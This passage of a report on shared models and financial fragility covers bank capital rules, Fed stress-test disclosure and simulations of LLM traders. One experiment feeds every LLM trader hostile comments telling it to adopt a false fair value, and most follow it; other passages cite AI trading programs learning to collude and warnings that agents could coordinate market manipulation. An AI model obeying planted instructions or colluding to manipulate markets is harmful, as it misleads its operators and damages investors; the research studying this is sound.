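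ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade association, estimated that capital for trading risk at the eight largest American banks would rise by about 89% if they used only the standard formula and by about 30% if they combined it with their own models. ISDA wants lower requirements, so these figures call for some caution, but they suggest that banks will still have a strong incentive to seek approval for their models. An industry statement that Mondo Visione published in early 2026 argued that internal models would not survive unless the approval tests were made easier. If the industry is right, the largest banks may end up measuring trading risk with the same formula.

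The whole package would lower capital requirements by about 5%, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026), whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20%. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of bank supervision, voted against it. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he objected to the combined effect of the package and changes to the Fed's stress tests. On December 1, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Fed was preparing to finalize the rules.

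Other countries have also moved slowly. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that most of the package has applied in the EU since 2025 and that the Bank of England issued its final rules in January 2026. The EU postponed the part on trading risk, first to 2026 and then to 2027, partly to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage to American ones.

### Checking models one bank at a time

In April 2011 the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to assign people who had not built a model to check its theory, compare its forecasts with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it.

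The quality of a model review depends on the people who do it. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new value-at-risk (VaR) model for the office that invested its spare deposits, and the office's reported VaR fell by about half. A spreadsheet used in the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made volatility look too low. The office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that year.

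Even a perfect review of this sort could miss the risk of a shared model. If twenty banks buy the same forecasting software, each can find that it works well for its own loans. No bank's reviewer is responsible for asking what happens if all twenty are wrong at the same time.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 in April, advises each bank to consider whether several of its own models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, but it does not address overlap between banks. It also recommends that banks check vendors' products and keep an inventory of their models. Supervisors could use these inventories to see which vendors' models are most common, which would be an easy first step toward measuring concentration.

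The new guidance is milder than the old. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. According to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), regulators plan to ask for public comments on these systems.

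### The Fed's secret stress-test models

Every year, the Fed estimates how much capital large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. It combines 21 models of loan losses, trading losses, income and other items to project each bank's finances over nine quarters. Since 2020, the result has helped set the bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital starts at 12% of its risk-weighted assets and falls to 9% in the scenario, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.6%, it needs a buffer of 3.6% on top of the basic minimum.

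The Fed assumes that banks do not shrink during the stress-test scenario. It wants them to have enough capital to keep lending in a recession, instead of selling assets to raise their capital ratios as the investment banks did in 2008. The test is meant to prevent forced selling, but it does not estimate the extra losses banks would suffer if several were in trouble at once.

For years the Fed published only a partial description of its stress-test models. It explained in the Federal Register (2019) that banks that knew every detail could change their business to get better results without becoming safer. They might all buy assets for which the models projected low losses, so that a shock to those assets would hurt every bank. They might also copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own. The Fed called this a "model monoculture" and worried that banks would overlook risks peculiar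 to themselves.

Some evidence supported these fears. One commenter pointed to the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies. Their regulator had published its model in full and then failed to update it. The companies were still meeting their official capital requirements in mid-2008, a few months before the government had to take them over.

Banks may have become more alike even without full disclosure. In 2019 Falk Bräuning and José Fillat of the Boston Fed found that the loan portfolios of the largest American banks had grown more similar since the stress tests began. Banks that did poorly on the tests had changed their portfolios to resemble those of banks that did well. Each bank's lending became more diversified, but the banks diversified in similar ways, so the system as a whole became more concentrated. Other changes after 2008 may explain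 some of this increase in similarity.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams showed in a theoretical model that a bank that can't predict how the regulator will treat a loan may refuse to make it, even if the loan is good for society. Outside experts can't correct errors in models they have never seen. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" in the tests, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal, was among the groups that sued the Fed over the tests in December 2024.

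### Publishing the models

In October 2025 the Fed reversed its position and published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) repeated the warning about a model monoculture but judged that the benefits of disclosure outweighed the drawbacks. It added that convergence could be partly good if banks adopted features of the Fed's models that measured risk better than their own.

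The Fed proposed basing its stress test on banks' balance sheets from September 30 rather than December 31, so that banks could not game the test by rearranging them after seeing the proposed scenario. The drawback is that the figures would be three months older.

Barr dissented, predicting in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would complain about models that were too harsh and keep quiet about those that were too lenient, gradually lowering requirements. He also expected banks to crowd into assets with favorable treatment and to spend less on their own risk management. By his figures, proposed changes to the models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 tests. The Fed said changes to its income model would largely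 offset this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' stress-test buffers until 2027 so it could consider comments on the models. Barr objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that this was the stagnation he had predicted. The Fed still ran the 2026 test, mostly with the previous year's models, but the results did not change the buffers.

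*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board approved the stress test reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. According to Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, and it expects the reforms to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without much changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks, and the larger loss will count (Bao, 2026). This should make it harder to design a portfolio around a single shock.

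It is too early to know whether banks' models will converge. CDO arrangers built their securities around S&P's rating software, which suggests banks will at least adjust their portfolios to the Fed's stress test. Banks have less freedom than the arrangers did, because they can't choose a different tester and the Fed can change the scenario each year.

A shared scenario can itself be a weakness. The Fed bases the main scenario in its bank stress test on past recessions, in which interest rates usually fell. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but a scenario with falling rates would have shown gains on those bonds.

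### Hedge-fund reports and Archegos

Since 2012, large hedge-fund managers have had to send American regulators confidential reports on their borrowing, investments and lenders. These reports let regulators add up positions that no single lender sees. Since December 2023, the managers have also had to report some emergencies within 72 hours, such as a loss of 20% of a fund's value in ten business days. By September 2025, regulators had postponed a set of more detailed requirements for the regular reports three times.

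The reports also have gaps. Archegos was a family office that managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang, and the rules exempt such firms from filing. It used derivatives with several banks to make huge bets on a few shares. In March 2021 the share prices fell, Archegos could not meet its margin calls, and the banks rushed to sell. They lost over $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. As with LTCM, each bank knew what Archegos owed it but not how much the firm had bet elsewhere.

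### Clearing and the demand for cash

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to move standard derivatives into clearinghouses. A clearinghouse stands between the buyer and the seller, so neither has to worry about the other failing. Each day it collects variation margin from members whose trades lost money and pays it to those whose trades gained, as in 1987. It also collects initial margin in advance, in case a member defaults. All members use the clearinghouse's prices, which prevents the valuation disputes that hurt LTCM in September 1998.

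Clearing reduces the danger that one firm's default will bring down others, but it requires firms to find cash quickly. Clearinghouses' daily calls for variation margin rose from an average of about $25 billion in February 2020 to $140 billion on March 9. Initial margin at clearinghouses rose by about $300 billion during March because their models, like VaR, responded to higher volatility. No large clearinghouse failed, and there was no general panic about who would pay. But the calls added to a rush for cash in which investors sold even US government bonds, and the Fed bought over $1 trillion of those bonds in about five weeks.

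Initial margin on derivatives outside clearinghouses stayed fairly steady that month. Most large firms calculate it with a single model that ISDA developed so that the two sides of a contract would agree on the amount. At the time, the industry normally updated the model only once a year, using data that included a period of stress. This shared model caused little forced selling because it did not respond to each day's prices. Clearinghouses used more varied models but raised their margin requirements together because all the models responded to volatility.

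European clearinghouses already had to use at least one of three methods to dampen such increases in margin. One method gives a 25% weight to margin calculated from a period of market stress. If margin based on recent prices doubles from 2 to 4 and the stressed figure is 8, the total rises from 3.5 to 5, or 43%. This method dampens increases in initial margin but not in variation margin, which has to cover each day's full loss.

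American regulators are now extending compulsory clearing to government bonds. It will start at the end of 2026 for some purchases and sales, and in mid-2027 for repos, according to the statement published by Mondo Visione. In a 2022 survey of repos outside clearinghouses, the US Office of Financial Research found that lenders asked for no haircut on more than 70% of loans against Treasury bonds. In LTCM's day, a 2% haircut was typical. Some lenders in the survey had other protection, such as offsetting trades with the same fund. Clearing should make it harder to borrow on such easy terms, but more funds will then have to meet the same clearinghouse's margin calls on the same day.

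## Tests of whether AI traders act alike, 2024 to 2026

American regulators left AI agents out of their 2026 guidance on banks' models, but economists have begun to test how such agents trade. Most tests use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as Claude and Gemini that learn from huge amounts of text and can be told to act as investors. The results look contradictory. LLM traders made similar choices in one experiment, did not follow the crowd in another and differed on whether to leave a troubled fund in a third. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets.

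### Seven models in 64 scenarios

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs the same 64 invented trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five answers. Andrew Lo, one of the researchers, had earlier investigated the quantitative funds' losses of August 2007 with Khandani.

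The analysis splits each trade into two parts. The corrective part is the response to the gap between price and fair value, and it pushes the price toward fair value. The residual is everything else. Suppose a model typically buys one share for every $2 of gap. If it buys 13 shares when the price is $100 and the fair value is $120, 10 of them are corrective and 3 are residual. The residual need not be a mistake, since the model may have a good reason to respond to a trend or an analyst.

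Residuals do little harm if they cancel out across traders. For N traders, the variance of their average residual is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of one trader's residual and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' residuals. More traders shrink the first term but not the second, which is therefore a floor. In the experiment σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. A thousand such traders would cancel out each other's quirks only about as well as two independent ones.

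The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs, measuring capability with a test of general knowledge and reasoning and, separately, with a public ranking of chatbots. On both measures, a pair's average score strongly predicted its correlation. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. If that holds more widely, firms that buy their models from different companies may get less variety than they expect.

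The evidence about companies is limited, though. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only about three of the 21 pairs had a common maker. The link with capability is stronger, but a weak model that answers erratically will have a low correlation with every other model, so capable models may look alike partly because they are more consistent. Research outside finance supports the main result. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 LLMs that found about 60% agreement on wrong answers, and another in which agreement increased with capability.

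### One false story for every trader

Ross and colleagues then put LLM traders into a simulated market for a single share. Its fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. The other participants were a market-maker and noise traders, who bought and sold at random.

As LLM traders replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to fair value. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and fair value (the tracking error) was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on a gap of any given size. Agreement among the traders helped here because their information was accurate.

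The researchers next added eight comments to what every trader read in each round. Vague, mixed comments did little harm. In a hostile version, all eight comments claimed that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one. A trader that accepts this when the fair value is $120 will think the share is worth about $90 and sell it at $100. Tracking error rose with the number of LLM traders, and in markets without noise traders it reached five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price toward fair value fell from 100% with the vague comments to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

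This test was extreme because every trader received the same false story in every round, with an instruction to act on it. The test had no human comparison group, and each market contained only one LLM, so we can't tell whether a mixture of LLMs would have resisted better. Still, investors who relied on the same few credit ratings before 2007 were in a similar position, since reasoning soundly from bad ratings would have led them all to the same mistake.

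The traders in the simulated market all started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this also made trading more alike, regardless of the model.

### Ignoring the crowd

LLMs copied each other less than people did in an experiment on herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals, replacing the professionals with four LLMs.

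In the game, a share is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one. A trader is in a cascade if it would make the same trade whatever its signal. It is herding if that trade also follows the majority of earlier ones.

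Averaged across models, the LLMs made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the LLMs' decisions and around 20% of the professionals'. When the LLMs ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Hansen and Lee (2026) give figures for each one in conference slides with the same title. In the simpler version of the game, Llama 3 was rational 98% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro were rational 37% and 38% of the time, less often than the professionals.

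Some of these decisions were also less rational than the label suggests. In the second version of the game, the price reacts too little to each trade because the market-maker doubts that there is any news, so copying others can be profitable. In one round, after four purchases, one sale and one pass, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that with a bad signal the share was worth 30, and it chose to sell.

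But the earlier trades were evidence too. If each purchase came from a good signal, it multiplied the odds of a high value by 7/3, and each bad signal divided them by 7/3. Four good signals and two bad ones, including the trader's own, give odds of about 5.4 to 1 and an expected value of about 84, so the trader should have bought. Hansen and Lee's figure, which allows for some random trading, is 83.

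The LLMs therefore herded less in part because they overlooked useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, rational decisions in this version fell from 97% to 19%, cascades rose from zero to 59%, and the average profit roughly quadrupled. A financial firm would probably give its traders such guidance, so the lower rate of herding may not hold in practice. The models also had some human habits, making rational decisions only 51% of the time when red stood for good news and green for bad.

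In a discussion of the paper, the economist Haoyang Liu asked what private information would mean for an AI trader, since almost everything it can read is public. Liu also pointed out that the human results date from before 2009. Hansen and Lee add that today's LLMs may be a poor guide to later ones. They did not study model monoculture, in which many traders rely on the same few models or on models that make the same errors. Two LLM traders that draw the same conclusion from the same news will sell together, even if neither observes the other.

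Experiments on price bubbles have also produced conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLM traders mostly kept prices near fair value, and their final wealth varied less than that of human traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), LLM traders had pronounced biases like those of human investors, and together these biases produced familiar market patterns. The choice of model may explain the conflict. *Machine Spirits* (2026) used markets of six traders over 50 periods and found that different LLMs behaved very differently.

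### A run on an invented fund

Selling together can also result from guesses about what other investors will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, tested AI investors in a fund with 50 members. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their shares for 1 each or stay. If W of them redeem, each member who stays receives

2 × θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in a hurry. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. It is therefore sensible to stay if everyone else stays and to leave if everyone else leaves. The same is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76.

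One group consisted of 30 investor programs that used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each started with no knowledge of the game and learned from its own payoffs over 500,000 rounds. They ended up acting in unison, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

The other group consisted of 30 copies of one LLM, DeepSeek R1, with identical instructions. In the middle range, some copies stayed because they predicted that all the copies would stay, since that was best for the group, while others left in case the rest did.

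Anand and colleagues then made the payoff risky. The fund paid a good return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The LLMs behaved as before, but the Q-learning investors became much too quick to redeem. A program that has lost everything a few times by staying rarely stays again, so it doesn't learn that staying pays better on average. In a third version, each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ. This made the LLMs more predictable, and they behaved much as economic theory predicts. The Q-learning investors still redeemed too often.

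Thirty separately trained programs acted together, while 30 copies of the same LLM did not, so a shared model was neither necessary nor sufficient for a run. This result comes from one LLM and one game, but it should make us cautious about predicting joint sales only from the number of firms using the same model.

Learning programs may also coordinate because coordinating is profitable. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs learned to collude. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987.

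### The theory of faster crises

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue from theory that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their model, traders decide whether to run or stay, and a crisis occurs if the fraction who run exceeds the financial system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. Staying costs c and earns b if there is no crisis.

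Speed matters because a slow trader may fail to get out. Suppose AI traders always get out in time, humans succeed with probability p, and AI traders make up a fraction μ of the total. A crisis then occurs whenever resilience is below

(c / b) × ((1 − μ) × p + μ).

If c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, this threshold is 0.30 with no AI traders, 0.40 when they are half the market and 0.50 when they are all of it. A system with resilience of 0.35 would be safe only in the first case. Traders who can leave quickly do more damage to those who remain, which gives everyone a stronger reason to leave early.

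Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI traders to judge the system's condition more precisely. This doesn't move the threshold, but it makes runs more complete, since fewer traders stay by mistake. If AI traders rely on the same public data, they can coordinate more easily, and a run may start simply because everyone expects one. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that a crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours.

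These conclusions rest on assumptions about AI traders, not observations of them. The experiment by Anand and colleagues supports the conclusions only in part. The Q-learning investors ran on the fund all at once, as the theory suggests, but the LLMs acted least alike when they knew the fund's condition exactly.

### Selling rules and replays of past crises

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI advisers manage part of their clients' money. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not LLMs, but Kohli based the correlation between different companies' models on the results of Ross and colleagues. Half of the advisers cut risk when volatility rises, and 30% halve a client's investments after a 15% loss.

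In September 2026 one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. At that concentration, the advisers' opinions were as varied as those of about two independent investors. Even an unlimited number of equal providers would raise that number only to 3.5. Concentration barely affected market-wide selling, because opinions mostly led advisers to swap one share for another, while the risk rules led them to sell everything at once.

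Advisers who checked risk every day and traded immediately made the worst five-day falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as they were with advisers who had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. Varying the volatility targets worked best when every adviser used such targets, reducing the worst falls by 65%, while slower trading worked better when they all sold after losses.

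Concentration did matter when only one company's model went wrong. A false, pessimistic signal that reached only the dominant provider pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers added. The table shows how the advisers changed the fall from peak to trough. The last column shows the results with the package of varied rules, slower trades and a circuit breaker also in place.

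| Episode | Actual fall | Advisers hold 5% of the market | Advisers hold 10% | 10%, with the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 1.7 points deeper | 2.5 points deeper | 0.7 points deeper |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.0 point shallower | 1.5 points shallower | 1.1 points shallower |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 6.1 points deeper | 8.6 points deeper | 2.5 points deeper |

The advisers did the most harm in 2020 because prices fell so fast. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought again when volatility subsided, before the market reached its low. Their sales still pushed prices down by as much as 6%.

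These replays rest on some strong assumptions. Kohli treats the actual returns of 20 large American companies as the fall that would have happened anyway, although in 2020 those returns already reflected selling by funds with similar volatility rules. In the replays, other investors don't learn to buy from the advisers at a discount or to sell ahead of them. The 1998 replay leaves out bonds and swaps, on which LTCM and its imitators lost much of their money. The difference between fast and slow falls is therefore more believable than any single figure in the table.

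### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of acting alike. If two LLM traders read the same report and both sell, Ross and colleagues would count their trades as similar. Hansen and Lee would count both decisions as rational as long as each trader followed its own information. Kohli would ask whether the traders had reduced their total shareholdings or only swapped one stock for another.

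How AI traders behave also depends on the task and the instructions. Hansen and Lee's traders almost never considered the market trend without extra guidance. But Kohli cites a 2024 study in which LLMs' forecasts of returns extrapolated recent gains and losses about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. LLMs may ignore the trend in an abstract game but extrapolate it when they forecast the price of a real share.

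Researchers disagree more sharply over remedies. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use purely mathematical models, with illustrative numbers, to argue that no amount of diversification among agents removes the risk from a shared model. They want limits on dependence on any single model. Kohli thinks regulators should focus on the selling rules instead. Seung Jung Lee also co-wrote the herding study.

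Both may be right about different dangers. A faulty update to a dominant model would hit most advisers at once. Having more providers would limit that damage, but it would do little about a rise in volatility that triggers the same rule everywhere. Kohli's result also depends on giving opinions a small role, since an adviser's view only tilts a long-term allocation while a risk rule can cut it in half. Similar models would be more dangerous if many advisers were free to leave the market whenever their models expected a crash.

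### Evidence from real markets

None of the experiments above used real money or real orders, and no one has directly tested the theories. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation, warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises, and the same caution applies to the other studies.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a test on real data. It uses the quarterly holdings reports of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024. Meng and Chen reason that if managers rely on similar AI signals, they will make similar mistakes in calm and in crisis, so their returns should be about equally spread out in both. If different levels of debt are the main problem, returns should spread out more in a crisis, because some managers have to sell sooner than others. In times of stress, the spread was 8% larger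 among AI users, a difference that could easily be chance, and 41% larger among other managers.

This fits Meng and Chen's theory but does not establish it. They acknowledge that quarterly data with few crises are a weak test, and the reports leave out short positions. The AI users may also have differed in other ways, for example by borrowing less. Meng and Chen estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger, but they assume that about 70% of managers use it, a figure they infer from the trend toward more similar holdings. The growth of index funds could also have made holdings more similar.

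Other findings address only part of the question. Meng and Chen cite research showing that AI-generated financial analysis makes investors' information less diverse. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) mentions evidence that hedge funds using generative AI earn 2% to 4% more a year than others, after adjusting for risk. Those returns give rivals a good reason to adopt generative AI, but they don't show whether the funds make the same trades.

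Kohli points out that large-scale data on trading by AI advisers do not yet exist. Regulators could collect such data without seeing any client's trades. Each platform would add up its clients' trades, and an encrypted calculation would combine the totals and add a little random noise to hide individuals. In Kohli's tests with 10 million clients, the noise changed the estimated number of independent decision-makers by about 0.002%.

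## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The experiments on AI traders left out much of what caused the damage in earlier crises, such as margin calls and nervous lenders. Officials have still begun to describe AI in terms that would fit the portfolio insurers of 1987 or the quantitative funds of 2007. The comparison works well for some uses of AI and poorly for others, depending largely on whether the users have borrowed money.

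### What officials have said

Kohli notes that Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, and Lily Bailey warned in 2020 that uniform deep-learning models might increase herding. Jon Danielsson had already criticized banks' shared risk models in 2001, and in 2024 he and Andreas Uthemann applied similar reasoning to AI. In May 2024 the European Central Bank also said that wide use of AI could increase herding and make markets move together more (ECB, 2024).

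Officials gave several more warnings within about two weeks in November 2026. Jonathan Hall, the FPC member who had written about pension funds' leverage, said AI trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Days later the Fed governor Michael Barr gave his fourth speech on AI in a year, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said traders who use a few models with overlapping training data could respond to news in similar ways, so a shared flaw or a manipulated input could disrupt whole markets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags* (2026).

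In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". An accompanying study found that firms using the same technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)). The Bank of England made a similar point about common technologies in its November report. Its Financial Policy Committee also concluded that markets could suffer when many agents react to similar information, even if every agent does what its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

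Barr suggested in February 2025 that AI agents told to maximize profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation (InvestmentNews). The Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that trading agents might need new regulation (Constantin 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

These are all warnings about what could happen. Barr said that few firms yet used generative AI to trade autonomously, and according to the FPC, firms make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. In a survey that the Bank of England and another British regulator published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Of the same firms, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents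 with broad autonomy.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic can first point to that 2%. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders believe AI agents are a long way from replacing them, partly because an agent might go rogue and partly because relationships matter in their work. Traders have a stake in that answer, but the survey supports them for now.

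A sceptic would add that shared models did not cause most of the damage in past crises. The funds that sold in 1987, 1998 and 2022 would mostly have had to sell, or have chosen to, whatever models they used. Leverage and similar positions can still cause trouble without AI. In the autumn of 2026, hedge funds that were cutting their debts helped push up French government bond yields, according to the Bank of England's market contacts. A regulator with limited time should arguably worry about such funds first.

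The experiments also give sceptics some support. LLMs followed the crowd less than finance professionals did in Hansen and Lee's game. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulations in which LLM agents coordinated less than simpler learning programs but were also less predictable. Fed governor Lisa Cook said in a speech, reprinted as InsuranceNewsNet's *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability* (2025), that generative AI in trading could increase financial stability as well as decrease it.

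The argument about leverage is much stronger than the one about low adoption, which is the weakest part of this case because adoption can grow as quickly as it did with portfolio insurance in 1987.

### Six episodes side by side

The table uses Japan in 2003 as its example of VaR limits because it is the clearest case of a spiral that such limits caused.

| Episode | What was shared | Leverage | Trigger | Speed | Who ended it |
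|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash, 1987 | Constraint: rules to sell as prices fell | Little or none among the insured funds | Trade deficit and a takeover-tax bill | Five trading days | The Federal Reserve, and companies buying back shares |
| LTCM, 1998 | Position: convergence trades | 27, rising to over 250 | Salomon's sales, then Russia's default | About three months | Fourteen creditors, then a Federal Reserve rate cut |
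| Mortgage ratings, 2007–08 | Model: assumptions about house prices | About 30 at investment banks | House prices stopped rising | Over a year | Governments and central banks |
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Position, which came from shared models | Probably 4 to 10 | A large sale by an unknown investor | About a week | No rescue; prices rebounded |
| Japanese banks, 2003 | Constraint: VaR limits | Normal for banks | Bond yields rose from very low levels | About three months | No rescue; yields stopped rising |
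| UK pension funds, 2022 | Constraint: collateral due within days | Up to 5 or more in pooled funds | The mini-budget | Three working days | The Bank of England |

Borrowers were at the center of five of these episodes. The exception is 1987, when portfolio insurers sold because they were following a selling rule, even though their clients were mostly pension funds without debt.

Central banks helped to end four of the six crises, and they had days or longer to do it. If AI shortens a crisis to minutes or hours, as Danielsson and Uthemann expect, officials will not have time to design a rescue. Cash buffers, circuit breakers and lending facilities would have to be in place already.

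### Methods that fail when everyone uses them

Portfolio insurance was a reasonable way for one pension fund to limit its losses, but it became dangerous when it covered $60 billion of shares. The pension hedges of 2022 were also sound for each scheme but dangerous when many schemes used them. These two cases are the strongest precedent for the FPC's concern that AI agents could harm the market while doing what their owners want.

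But some methods become safer as more people use them, as Ross and colleagues showed in a simulated market where traders had accurate information. The effect depends on how users respond to a fall in price. Traders who buy a share because it has become cheap steady the market, while traders who sell because they have lost money make it less stable. An AI tool that limits a client's losses therefore resembles portfolio insurance much more than a tool that looks for bargains does.

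The mortgage ratings are an exception to this pattern of good methods that stop working. Many people used them, but the method was bad from the start and would have misled even a lone investor.

### Crowding that no single firm can see

A quantitative fund in July 2007 knew its own portfolio but not how many other funds held a similar one. A firm that trades with an AI model is in much the same position, because it knows who supplies its model but not what instructions its rivals give theirs or what those rivals hold.

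Ordinary market statistics might not reveal the danger either. In Kohli's simulations, AI advisers that managed 15% of the market barely raised its yearly volatility, from 19.5% to 19.7%. But in the worst 1% of five-day periods, their trades alone pushed prices down by at least 2.16%. The figure was 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market and 1.41% when they managed 5%.

LTCM's history suggests that being able to see crowded trades would not solve this. Many traders knew about the Royal Dutch and Shell trade and joined it anyway. In 2026, banks' client data showed record crowding before July's losses. A manager who sees that a trade is crowded may stay in it because it is making money.

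Better figures could still help regulators decide where to look. Kohli combined the advisers' total trades, the market's volatility and an estimate of price impact into an index of fragility. Measured over the first half of a simulated market's history, the index explained 56% of the differences in how bad the later falls were, while the concentration of AI suppliers explained none. The test covered a wide range of simulated markets, but they all followed the same basic model as the index, so the index may do worse in real ones.

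### Common data and suppliers

The three big rating agencies are the closest precedent for a few AI companies serving a whole industry. Kohli cites an estimate that three AI companies received 88% of what businesses spent on access to models in late 2025. He also cites a study that found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' measures of sentiment.

Rating agencies had a legal power that AI suppliers lack, because capital rules relied on their ratings. No rule makes an investor sell when an AI model's forecast worsens. Investors also choose and pay for their own AI models, whereas issuers chose and paid the rating agencies. That removes one reason for suppliers to give flattering answers, though a bank that wants a low capital charge might still prefer a model that makes its trades look safe.

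Kohli's results raise a different doubt, because greater concentration among suppliers did not increase market-wide selling. When advisers traded heavily on their opinions, the worst falls were slightly smaller with a single supplier (1.44%) than with fully independent opinions (2.05%). Kohli attributes this to large orders in individual shares, which absorb some of the impact of general selling. The advantage largely disappeared when price impact was proportional to the amount sold, so it is a weak argument for concentration.

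The ratings suggest that shared data can matter more than the number of suppliers. A fourth agency would not have helped if it had estimated default rates from the same years of rising house prices. For AI, asking whether models learned from the same material is therefore more useful than counting the companies that sell them.

A common supplier can also go offline. Its users would then stop trading rather than sell together, which could still be serious if they were the main buyers. Computer delays on October 19, 1987 had a similar effect by driving away index arbitrageurs.

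### Automatic selling rules

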